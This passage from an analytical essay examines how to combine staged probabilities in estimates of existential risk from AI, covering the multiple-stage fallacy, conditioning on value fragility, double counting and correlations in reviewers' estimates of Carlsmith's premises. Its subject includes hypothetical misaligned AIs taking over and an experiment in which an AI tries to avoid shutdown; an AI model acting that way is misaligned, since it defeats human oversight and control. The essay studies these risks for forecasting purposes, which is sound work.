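The result extends to any number of stages. If two probabilities both rise with x, their product does too, so we can apply the result again to the product and the third stage's probability. *An inequality for correlated measurable functions* (2008) covers families of such functions.

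An estimator may also be unsure about other premises, such as how badly developers aim training. If bad aim and fragility are independent, and neither ever makes a stage less likely, the inequality still holds. The stage probabilities are then "associated", in the terms of *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, which means that no two functions that rise with them can have a negative covariance. But if developers would aim much better in worlds where value is fragile, bad aim and fragility would be negatively correlated, and the inequality could fail.

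Multiplying the averages gives the right answer if the estimator is certain about F, because p(1 − p) in the formula is then zero, or if F affects only one stage, because one of the brackets is then zero. The error is largest when every stage is certain with F and impossible without it. In this example, the true total would then be 0.5, but multiplying the averages would give 0.125.

### When F lowers one of the factors

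The inequality reverses for two stages if F raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. *On some inequalities of Chebyshev type* (Shidlich and Chaichenko, 2015) notes this reversal in general for a rising function and a falling one. F might make takeover less likely, for example, if takeover required many AIs with different goals to cooperate.

With three stages, whether the shortcut gives too low or too high a total depends on the sizes of the effects. Suppose we swap the takeover figures in the example, so that takeover has a probability of 0.3 if F is true and 0.5 if it is false. The true total is then 0.1315, almost exactly what the shortcut gives. The link between misalignment and loss still pushes the total up, but takeover now pushes it down by nearly as much. If the takeover figures are 0.1 and 0.7, the average is still 0.4 and the shortcut still gives 0.13, but the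 true total is only 0.0625, so assuming independence roughly doubles the estimate.

This reversal is more likely to come from a change in what the last stage measures. An estimator might replace L with the value lost, h − a, which fell from 0.30 to 0.19 in the earlier example where F applied to both humans and AIs.

With those losses and the same probabilities for M and T, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.076 if F is true and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.018 if it is false, for an average of 0.047. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.245 = 0.049, which is slightly too high. So even when assuming independence understates the probability of a nearly worthless future, an estimator could be wrong to raise their estimate of how much value is at risk.

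### Overconfidence in F

The critic who suspects that believers in fragility get inflated totals has a point, but the inflation comes from overconfidence in F rather than from the multiplication. If someone's evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for F but they reason as though F were certain, their total is 0.38 instead of 0.2005. This error is more than twice as large as the one from assuming independence, which makes the total too low.

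When the estimator handles F correctly, the total rises in a straight line with the probability of F:

P(M and T and L) = 0.021 + 0.359 × P(F).

Raising the probability of F by ten percentage points adds about 3.6 points to the total. Someone who gives F only 30% but combines the stages correctly gets 12.9%, almost the same total as someone who gives F 50% and wrongly assumes independence.

### Imagining a stage without learning from it

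Few estimators would knowingly multiply unconditional averages, but they may write P(T|M) without really updating on M, as Carlsmith warned, and this is much the same mistake.

*Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. His early wins were evidence that Silver was wrong about the race in a way that also made Trump more likely to pass the later stages.

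Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. The explanation in *Multiple stage fallacy* is that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than they would if it happened. For F, this means that an estimator who imagines a misaligned AI doesn't become much more inclined to think that value is fragile.

Suppose that the estimator in the three-stage example conditions on the earlier stages but raises belief in F too little, to 0.6 after misalignment instead of 0.8, and to 0.65 after takeover instead of 0.87. The estimator then gives takeover a probability of 0.42 and loss a probability of 0.74, so the total is 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.74, or about 16%.

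How far belief in F should rise depends on why the estimator expected misalignment. For a developer who aims badly, the earlier figures put the probability of misalignment at 99% if F is true and 95% if F is false. Misalignment is likely either way, so supposing it happens raises belief in F only from 50% to 51%. For a developer who aims fairly well, the figures are 90% and 30%, and belief in F rises from 50% to 75%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to aim badly, so on their view, supposing that misalignment happens should barely change anyone's belief in F.

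The fallacy has other parts that don't involve F, so they would affect even someone certain that F was true. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares notes that a "reasonably uncertain" answer at each of n stages gives a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. When Soares tested himself, his figures for a three-stage version gave 77%, but his quick guesses for the six-stage version gave 69%.

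### A dispute about conditioning

A recent exchange shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, split the path to catastrophe into five stages:

- We build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated alignment methods fail too (30%).
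- We don't see a warning and shut the AIs down in time (40%).
- The AIs are able to defeat humanity (80%).

Multiplying the probabilities gives 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying this isn't enough to avoid the fallacy. Harms objected in particular to taking an "outside view" of each step, since a person who is deep in a chain of imagined events can't rely on a general sense of what seems reasonable. Judging each step this way can also make the risk look too high. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% sounds about right, and gets a 63% chance that everyone dies.

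Harms brings in fragile value at the second stage. He thinks value is complex and fragile, so he wouldn't think current language models were aligned even if they behaved well in every test. If the fragility of value affects whether ordinary training works, it should also affect whether better methods work.

Suppose that Bentham's Bulldog gave F a probability of 50%, and that each of the two kinds of alignment method had a 50% chance of failing if F is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The average is 30%, as in his list. But if ordinary training has already failed, belief in F should rise to 83%, and the chance that the better methods fail should rise to 43%. The total would then be 3.7% instead of 2.6%. If his second 30% already allows for the first failure, however, the 2.6% needs no adjustment. The list doesn't show whether it does, and the two identical figures at most hint that it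 doesn't.

### Learning from people who believe in F

Some critics of staged estimates argue that conditioning carefully on shared assumptions isn't enough. People usually estimate the risk from AI because someone else thinks it is high. If a believer in F expected misalignment and takeover and a sceptic didn't, each of these stages that the sceptic imagines happening is evidence that the believer understands something the sceptic doesn't. Similarly, someone who has lost three bets in a row to the same opponent should hesitate before making a fourth, even if they had a separate reason for each bet and can't see how the opponent keeps winning.

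This is difficult to apply to an imagined future. The sceptic knows the believer would have been right twice, but not which part of the believer's thinking was responsible. They can give more weight to the believer's number for the next stage, but they can't reason their way to it.

The argument applies only where the two people made different predictions. If both thought misalignment was 95% likely, its occurrence gives the sceptic no reason to defer to the believer. The believer could also be right about the early stages for reasons unrelated to fragility, such as poor aim, and still be wrong about L. Nor does the argument justify raising F twice, once for the misalignment and again for the believer's having predicted it, because these are not independent pieces of evidence.

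### Is it safe to multiply stages at all?

Yudkowsky responded to the fallacy by recommending that people stop using this style of reasoning, which *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him as calling "a doomed methodology". A commenter on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokes that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares have found a real problem, but attributes it to two avoidable mistakes: failing to condition properly and treating optional stages as required.

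The reply is right about the mathematics. The three-stage chain 0.5 × 0.46 × 0.872 gives exactly the right total, and splitting it further wouldn't change that total if the new conditional probabilities were correct. In an example from the same post, someone splits a claim with a probability of 0.9 into 24 steps. Giving each step 0.95 sounds generous, but the product is only 0.29. For the product to be 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.996. That feels too confident, but the earlier steps often justify it.

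Carlsmith defended decomposition in his answers to Soares. Some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Leaving such a claim whole would hide how many unlikely things it requires. He thinks that where some underlying factor links the premises, a good version of the argument should make that factor a premise itself. His candidates included a fast takeoff in AI abilities, general incompetence in civilisation's response, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. F isn't among them, but it is the same kind of factor.

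Soares's remedy for the fallacy was to compare a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival. That comparison is useful, but F can distort the account of survival too.

### Two routes to disaster

Suppose two companies each build a powerful AI, and either AI alone could cause a disaster. Each does so with a probability of 0.8 if F is true and 0.2 if F is false. Once we know whether F is true, the two outcomes are independent. F again has a probability of 0.5, so each AI's overall probability of causing a disaster is 0.5.

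If the two outcomes were independent, the probability that both AIs turn out safe would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the risk would be 0.75. But if F is true, the probability that both are safe is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and if F is false, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The average is 0.34, so the true risk is 0.66.

| Disaster requires | Total assuming independence | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs to go wrong | 0.25 | 0.34 |
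| Either AI to go wrong | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Both errors arise because a shared premise makes the AIs more likely to go wrong together and also more likely to turn out safe together. When one failure is enough to cause disaster, some failures happen in worlds where disaster was already happening, so they add nothing to the total. With ten companies, assuming independence would give a risk of 99.9%, while the true figure is about 95%.

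Adding the two routes' probabilities instead would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or certain disaster, because it counts twice the cases where both AIs fail. Addition works only for routes that exclude one another, and even then small overestimates add up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that people seldom add the probabilities explicitly. They call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would bring it about, and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

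### Survival as a list of things that must go right

Arguments for a high risk from AI often have this form. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to quickly outperform human scientists. F doesn't link these advantages, since a machine's speed has nothing to do with whether value is fragile. But F is relevant to broader lists of what humanity needs to get right.

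Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks humanity will survive only if the state of the world allows someone to use AI to make things safe, researchers solve the technical alignment problem in time, and the organisations involved work well enough to use the solution. Each requirement breaks down into several more. If failing any one of them leads to disaster, a long list makes survival look very unlikely.

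He acknowledges that the requirements aren't independent, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of their separate chances. He thinks the main link between them is human competence, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He therefore thinks that adding more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

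Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be very competent and has a 99% chance of clearing each of ten hurdles. Otherwise, its chance of clearing each one is 50%. The average chance per hurdle is about 55%, and multiplying ten of these together, as if the hurdles were independent, gives a 0.25% chance of survival. The true chance is about 9%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Ruin is still very likely, but adding more hurdles lowers the chance of survival only slightly, to about 8% with twenty.

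F could play a similar part, because it affects how good a solution has to be. If value isn't fragile, a rougher solution might be enough, so researchers would need less time and an organisation could make more mistakes. Other readers of Carlsmith's report have pointed out, much as Soares does, that the future could still go badly if one of the six premises fails. For instance, alignment might be easy and cheap, but companies that skipped it to save even that small cost could still drive out the ones that paid. The damage these companies did would depend partly on how small a flaw in an AI's values could be ruinous.

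Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report contain a simpler list. To reach 2070 alive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that is fairly easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offers the numbers as an illustration, not as his own view.)

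Carlsmith replied that the total depends mostly on whether humanity really needs all three. There is some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, and a fairly incompetent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Whether humanity needs all three may depend partly on F. Suppose the three conditions are independent, and that humanity needs all of them if F is true but any two if it is false. Then the probability of survival is 22.5% if F is true and 67.5% if it is false. An estimator who gives F a probability of 50% should put survival at 45%, twice what the original list implies. Anyone who treats all three conditions as necessary has in effect assumed that F is true.

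## When a premise is counted twice

The number of times F appears in an estimate doesn't show whether it has been double counted, so a critic who suspects believers in fragility of counting one idea three times needs another test. In the three-stage example, F raised all three probabilities, but the total of 0.2005 was exactly right because each probability was conditional on the earlier stages. Averaging the totals with and without F gives the same answer and uses F's probability only once.

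Double counting happens when an estimator enters the same consideration twice as if it were new, so it moves the total more than it should. This usually occurs because a word changes meaning between stages, or because someone applies a correction or evidence that the numbers already include.

### When "misaligned" changes its meaning

Suppose training leaves some lasting error in an AI's values with probability 0.9. The error is severe with probability 0.3 and slight with probability 0.6. If the AI takes over, the future is nearly worthless with probability 0.95 after a severe error and 0.30 after a slight one. To keep the arithmetic short, treat takeover as certain. The total is

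0.3 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.285 + 0.18 = 0.465.

An estimator who counts any lasting error as misalignment should therefore put the probability of loss at 0.465 / 0.9, or about 0.52. The estimator may easily use 0.95 instead, because the phrase "a misaligned AI has taken over" brings a severe case to mind. That gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, nearly twice the correct total of 0.465.

F makes this mistake hard to see. If F were certain and covered these slight errors, they would be about as ruinous as severe ones, and 0.855 would be right. So an estimator who arrives at 0.855 has in effect assumed that F is true, whatever probability they claim to give it.

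The gap can widen when takeover isn't certain. If takeover follows a severe error half the time and a slight one a fifth of the time, the correct total is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.18. Using the severe-error figures at both later stages gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.43.

An estimator can catch this mistake by replacing the word "misaligned" at every stage with a description of the error and checking that the descriptions match. The description should include what the AI is for, because Carlsmith expects an instruction-following AI to tolerate much more error than a sovereign. If an estimator bases a high P(M) on sovereigns, the later stages must also be about sovereigns.

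The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is partly about this point. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends the book and says MacAskill's review called current AIs "imperfectly" aligned but not "catastrophically" misaligned. If that description is right, the odd behaviour of today's AIs is evidence only for misalignment in the broad sense, while the book's conclusion depends on severe misalignment.

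Bensinger agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but he worries that AIs will keep finding new and better options, so their goals have to hold up in cases nobody anticipated or trained for. He expects the goals to be the tangle of drives the book describes, so attempts to make them robust would succeed in some respects but not "in every respect that matters". Like Yudkowsky, he thinks a close miss is unlikely.

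In the example's terms, Bensinger is saying that nearly all the errors will be severe. If the 0.9 consisted of 0.85 severe and 0.05 slight, the correct total would be about 0.82, and using 0.95 for every case would raise it only slightly. This is a good defence against the charge of shifting meanings, and it relies on aiming accuracy rather than F. But the phrase "in every respect that matters" may reintroduce F. A set of goals could fail in one respect and succeed in all the others, and the claim that one such failure ruins the future is close to F.

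MacAskill replied in the comments that Bensinger had misunderstood several of his views, and that none of Bensinger's points showed that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10%, "though it depends on what exactly you mean by that".

### From a specification defect to an existential outcome

Much else has to happen before even a severe error in an AI's goal causes a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the paths to disaster into steps and set out what argument each step needs. Their failure-mode analysis gives no probability of extinction.

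The analysis begins with specification. Let H be a plan's score by human standards, and S its score on the criterion that designers give the AI. The two scores can differ harmlessly. For example, if S is always twice H plus three, both rank plans in the same order. The specification is defective only if at least one of the plans that score highest on S is unacceptable to humans. Even then, the AI might not carry out that plan, because an acceptable plan could tie with it or a safeguard could block it. A trained AI also doesn't necessarily maximise the criterion used to train it.

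Sienicki and Sienicki give the same 2ε bound on the loss from errors that are small everywhere. They caution that it limits only the loss in H, so it doesn't guarantee safety if H itself omits a critical constraint.

For a defect to end in an existential catastrophe by way of a disaster, roughly the following must happen:

- The AI's behaviour has serious effects in the real world.
- Those effects spread widely.
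- People fail to stop them.
- The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
- Efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail.

The end point is human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Some steps may happen together, and a path can start partway down the list. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path.

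F bears on only some of this. It is a reason to think that the plan scoring highest on S may be terrible by human standards and lead to a future worth little, but not that a failure in one country's electricity grid will spread to its hospitals or that engineers won't be able to repair the grid. An estimator who raises the probability of every step because "value is fragile" is applying F to steps it doesn't bear on. F could affect recovery indirectly, since an AI that sees little worth in a human-run future has more reason to obstruct a recovery, but the estimator should then state that link and quantify it.

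F matters again at the end, because none of the three end points is the same as L. Humans could stay numerous and prosperous after permanently losing their influence, and whether that future is nearly worthless depends on what the AIs do with the rest of it. Even extinction counts as existential in the analysis only because it is assumed to end humanity's prospects too, which might not be true if worthy successors took over.

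An estimator can't take P(M) from one report, P(T|M) from another and P(L|M,T) from a third without checking what each author meant. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates based on different conditions, time horizons or end points can't be combined directly.

They also describe how conditional probabilities can mislead when the world improves. A safety measure might mainly prevent the catastrophes that were easiest to recover from. The chance of recovering if a catastrophe happened would then fall, even though the overall risk had fallen.

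The same can happen with errors in an AI's values. If developers learned to eliminate every slight error but no severe ones, P(M) would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The probability of loss given misalignment and takeover would rise from 0.52 to 0.95, because only severe errors would remain. The total would fall from 0.465 to 0.285. An estimator who updated the loss figure but forgot to update P(M) would get 0.855 again and conclude that better training had almost doubled the risk.

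### Definitions that include the bad outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki define misalignment as a divergence from the objectives or constraints that people intended the AI to have. Other writers define it by results. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky asks for good reason to believe that an AI powerful enough to be pivotally useful "will not kill literally everyone". He doesn't ask for provable alignment or for a superintelligence that shares exact human values. An AI with rather odd values could meet his standard.

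An estimator can use either kind of definition, but the later numbers have to fit it. Suppose that, in the example of severe and slight errors, an AI counts as misaligned only if the future would be nearly worthless under its control. P(M) is then 0.465 instead of 0.9, and P(L|M,T) is 1, because every AI that meets the definition produces a loss if it takes over. An estimator who keeps the 0.52 from the broad definition gets 0.465 × 0.52, or about 0.24. That is roughly half the correct total, because the estimator has discounted the harmless errors twice, once by leaving them out of M and again at L.

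If the definition is based on a bad outcome other than L, some further discount may be right, because an AI that would kill everyone might go on to build something of value. But an AI that would spare humans might pass Yudkowsky's test and still cause a loss by wasting nearly everything else. An estimate that starts from his test would have to include such AIs separately.

The takeover stage can have the same problem. Carlsmith's narrow definition of misalignment, for example, already depends partly on what an AI is likely to do. Suppose an estimator goes further and calls an AI misaligned only if it would attempt a takeover. P(T|M) should then be the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the earlier example of a near-miss AI with F true, the AI made an attempt in two cases out of three and had a 43% chance of taking over overall. Given an attempt, its chance of success was (0.30 + 0.999) /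 2, or about 65%. Multiplying by 43% instead would lower the estimate twice for the case in which the AI doesn't try.

An estimator can check for mismatches in both directions by asking how many of the AIs that meet the definition of M and take over would still leave a future worth having. If none would, P(L|M,T) has to be 1, and if many would, the severe-case figure is too high.

### One piece of evidence applied at every stage

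An estimator can keep every definition fixed and still count the same evidence more than once. In the three-stage example, the correct probabilities were 0.5, 0.46 and 0.872. Suppose the estimator finds evidence that doubles the odds of F, from 1:1 to 2:1. This raises the probability of F from 0.5 to 0.667, so the total should rise to 0.021 + 0.359 × 0.667, or about 0.26.

The estimator might instead reason that evidence for F is also evidence for misalignment, takeover and loss, and so double the odds of each.

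| | Before | After changing the odds of F once | After doubling the odds of every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| P(T\|M) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| P(L\|M,T) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The last total must be wrong. It is higher than 0.38, which is what the estimate would be if F were certain, and evidence that bears only on F can't raise the estimate above that.

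All three stages rise in the correct column too, so it isn't a mistake to let one piece of evidence affect each of them. The mistake is to give it its full strength every time. By Bayes' rule, the estimator should multiply the odds of a stage by

P(evidence | the stage happens) / P(evidence | the stage doesn't happen),

taking the earlier stages as given in both. Before the new evidence, the probability of F was 0.8 if misalignment occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. The evidence is twice as likely if F is true, so the multiplier for misalignment is

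(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5.

For takeover, the multiplier is only about 1.07. Once an AI is misaligned, F is likely whether or not takeover follows (probability 0.87 if it does and 0.74 if it doesn't), so more evidence for F barely changes the probability of takeover. The multiplier for loss is about 1.45.

A reader can check for this error by comparing each number with its upper limit, which is the value it would have if F were certain. Here the limits are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, and the 0.63 for takeover exceeds its limit of 0.5. This check catches only large errors. If a piece of evidence raises the odds of F by 10% and the estimator raises the odds of every stage by 10%, the total comes to 0.22 instead of 0.21, and no number exceeds its limit. But ten independent pieces of evidence of that size, handled the same way, would give a total of 0.47 instead of 0.28.

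Sometimes a piece of evidence bears on two stages for different reasons. An experiment might show both that training fails to instill the intended goals and that the resulting AI tries to avoid shutdown. The shutdown finding could then raise P(T|M) above the limit that F sets, because it isn't about fragility. The estimator should be able to name the part of the evidence that bears on takeover and that they haven't already used for misalignment.

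### Routes that overlap

People sometimes list several routes to AI disaster: misalignment, misuse, and the possibility that somebody gives the AI the wrong values even if alignment goes well. Someone who believes that value is fragile will find the last especially worrying, since even slightly wrong values could be ruinous, but they may have already counted that risk under misalignment or misuse.

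*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides misalignment into two kinds of failure. In a specification failure, people don't correctly express what they want. In a generalisation failure, the AI learns to pursue something else even though the specification was correct. Under this classification, "misspecified values" is part of misalignment, so it can't also be a separate route.

Suppose the specification is wrong with probability 0.3, the AI fails to learn the goal it was given with probability 0.4, and both happen with probability 0.2. At least one goes wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is the P(M) of the three-stage example. If the later stages are equally likely after either kind of failure, adding "misspecified values" as a new route adds 0.3 × 0.46 × 0.872, or 0.12, to the estimate. The total rises from 0.20 to 0.32, although the actual risk is the same. Combining the two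 routes as if they were independent gives 0.30, which is only slightly closer to 0.20.

The overlap of 0.2 could easily be larger or smaller. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the two kinds of failure often interact and make each other worse. An estimator who wants to list them separately therefore has to divide the cases so that they don't overlap. The probability that the specification is wrong is 0.3, and the probability that it is right but the AI learns something else is 0.2, which gives a total of 0.5.

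An estimator can test whether a proposed route is new by trying to describe a case in which it leads to disaster and none of the routes already on the list does. Misuse passes, since an AI can faithfully serve a person with harmful aims. Misspecified values fail if M means that the AI's values differ from the ones people intended, but pass if M means only that the AI doesn't pursue the goal somebody gave it, which is how some people use the word. Adding this route may therefore not be a mistake, but the estimator needs to say what M means.

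Developers might give an AI exactly the values they intended, and those values might be bad. This case also passes on either meaning. MacAskill told Bensinger that he expects people to ruin the future "even if alignment is fine". That is a real risk, and F may make it worse. But if humans are still in control, it lowers the value of the human-run future and doesn't belong in the probability of an AI takeover.

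Even distinct routes can happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may involve AIs that act on their own, and that competition between companies may weaken everyone's safeguards. They therefore group the probabilities they add by outcome rather than by cause. One group contains the existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and the other contains those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human influence. No outcome can be in both groups, so their probabilities can safely be added however much the causes interact.

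### Correcting for correlation after conditioning

Estimators who know that assuming independence makes a total too low may raise a total even when its stage probabilities already account for the connection between stages, which counts that connection twice. In the three-stage example, ignoring the connection gave 0.13 instead of 0.2005, so multiplying by about 1.54 corrected the total. The probabilities 0.5, 0.46 and 0.872 already include this correction, since the last two would have been 0.40 and 0.65 without the connection. Multiplying their product by 1.54 gives 0.31, which is too high.

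Yudkowsky's first advice in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is to multiply conditional probabilities. Someone who has fully done so has already accounted for the correlation between the stages.

An estimate is harder to correct when it has been only partly conditioned. The estimator who raised their belief in F too little after each stage used 0.42 for takeover and 0.74 for loss, and got a total of 0.16. Multiplying that by 1.54 gives 0.24, which is too high because the two numbers already included part of the correction. The estimator should correct those two numbers instead of multiplying the total.

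A good way to find out how much correction remains is to ask the estimator at each stage how likely they think F is. In the example, the answers should be 0.5 for misalignment, 0.8 for takeover and 0.87 for loss. An estimator who answers 0.5 every time hasn't conditioned at all, so their estimate needs the full correction.

Bensinger avoids the problem in a different way. He lists several claims that he thinks MacAskill's optimism depends on, judges them as a group, and finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them hold. He says he isn't arguing that the claims are unlikely to all be true just because there are many of them, since that would be the multiple-stage fallacy. Judging the claims together leaves no separate numbers to correct, but it also makes the judgement harder to check. MacAskill replied that he didn't hold several of the views on the list.

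## What reviewers' estimates show about correlation between stages

If F affects several stages, people who accept it should give higher probabilities than sceptics at each of those stages. The best public data for checking this come from the reviews that Open Philanthropy requested of Carlsmith's 2021 report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews and a summary of each reviewer's probabilities. Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. The table shows their answers for the three premises closest to M, T and L, with the log-odds in brackets.

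| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% (−0.41) | 20% (−1.39) | 50% (0.00) |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% (−1.73) | 30% (−0.85) | 75% (1.10) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% (1.10) | 95% (2.94) | 98% (3.89) |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% (0.62) | 50% (0.00) | 90% (2.20) |
| Eli Lifland | 75% (1.10) | 80% (1.39) | 95% (2.94) |
| Neel Nanda | 70% (0.85) | 64% (0.58) | 98% (3.89) |
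| Christian Tarsney | 50% (0.00) | 50% (0.00) | 80% (1.39) |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% (−6.91) | 0.5% (−5.29) | 98% (3.89) |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.20) | 70% (0.85) |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and spread out probabilities near 0% and 100%, so a change from 0.1% to 1% is larger in log-odds than a change from 40% to 50%.

The other three reviewers did not give a separate probability for each premise. David Wallace gave no number for catastrophe, an anonymous computer scientist gave none for alignment difficulty, and Soares gave two probabilities that each covered several premises.

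### Thirteen positive correlations out of fifteen

Six premises make fifteen pairs. For each pair, the correlation measures whether reviewers who gave a high estimate for one premise also tended to give a high estimate for the other. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of log-odds fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

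One published analysis of the reviews found that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. If each sign were an independent toss of a fair coin, 13 or more positives would occur only 0.4% of the time. But the analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The correlations aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The figure is also the probability of seeing this many positives if only chance were at work, which is different from the probability that chance produced them. The analyst also wondered whether they would have included the calculation in the post if it had pointed the other way.

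How the analyst divided Soares's estimates among the premises matters a lot. Soares had put 95% on a claim that roughly combined premises 2 and 3, and 95% on another that combined premises 4 to 6. The analyst split these evenly, which gave Soares 97.5% on each of premises 2 and 3 and 98.3% on each of premises 4 to 6. Soares never stated those five numbers, all of which are high.

In the nine complete reviews alone, ten of the 15 correlations are positive. Adding Soares's split numbers raises the count to 14, though one of those correlations, between alignment difficulty and catastrophe, is only 0.006. Adding the five numbers that Wallace gave brings the count to 13, which matches the published figure. The high count therefore depends on Soares, a very worried reviewer whose answers somebody else had to split.

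### Thorstad's effect on the correlations

To calculate a correlation, take each reviewer's log-odds for two premises and subtract the average for that premise. Call the results x and y. The correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where Σ means the sum over reviewers. Here are the results for the nine complete reviews, and for the eight that remain without Thorstad.

| Pair of premises | Reviewers | Σxy | Σx² | Σy² | r |
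|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | All nine | 46.69 | 54.54 | 46.39 | 0.93 |
| | Without Thorstad | 8.55 | 7.55 | 15.43 | 0.79 |
| Alignment difficulty and catastrophe | All nine | −6.49 | 54.54 | 17.67 | −0.21 |
| | Without Thorstad | 5.52 | 7.55 | 14.60 | 0.53 |
| Disempowerment and catastrophe | All nine | −0.94 | 46.39 | 17.67 | −0.03 |
| | Without Thorstad | 8.81 | 15.43 | 14.60 | 0.59 |

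Reviewers who expected alignment to be hard also expected high-impact failures to end in disempowerment, whether or not Thorstad's estimates are included. The correlation between alignment difficulty and catastrophe, however, is negative with his estimates and positive without them. He gave alignment difficulty one chance in a thousand, but put 98% on catastrophe if the earlier premises came true. His contribution to Σxy is −10.68, while the other eight reviewers contribute +4.19 combined.

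Thorstad's answers are consistent, because someone can think AI is very unlikely to disempower humanity and also think it would be terrible if it did. His low numbers have more influence on the log-odds scale than they would on other scales. If we use the plain probabilities instead, the correlation for all nine is +0.14.

The correlation of 0.53 without him is also inconclusive, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.90. If we also drop Anonymous 1, who gave high estimates for the earlier premises and a fairly low 70% for catastrophe, the correlation rises to 0.76. The correlation depends too heavily on individual reviewers to support much of a conclusion about F.

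### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, forecasters with unusually good tournament records. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twenty of the 21 gave usable numbers for the three premises. Some of them answered 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds, so a fair comparison has to use the order of the answers instead of their size.

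| Rank correlation | Nine reviewers | Twenty superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Alignment difficulty and catastrophe | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Disempowerment and catastrophe | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The strong link between alignment difficulty and disempowerment mostly disappears in the superforecasters' estimates. With twenty people, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of theirs does.

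Some of the superforecasters' answers may not be conditional probabilities. One superforecaster gave six numbers that multiply to less than 0.01%, but put the overall risk at 5%. This person's last three numbers were 7%, 5% and 6%, which look more like three guesses at how likely a disaster is than like conditional probabilities for successive stages. Another gave numbers that multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall risk at 15%. If people answer this way, a correlation between their estimates for two stages is weak evidence of how they think one stage affects the likelihood of the next.

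The catastrophe answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median was 20% among the ten superforecasters with expertise in AI and 95% among the eleven without it. After they discussed the questions and updated their answers, the group's median was 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He wasn't inclined to defer to them on this premise, which he considers substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't obviously help anyone judge what a universe run by AIs would be worth.

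### Other causes that would produce the same pattern

Even if the link between alignment difficulty and disempowerment in the nine reviewers' estimates is real, F is only one possible cause.

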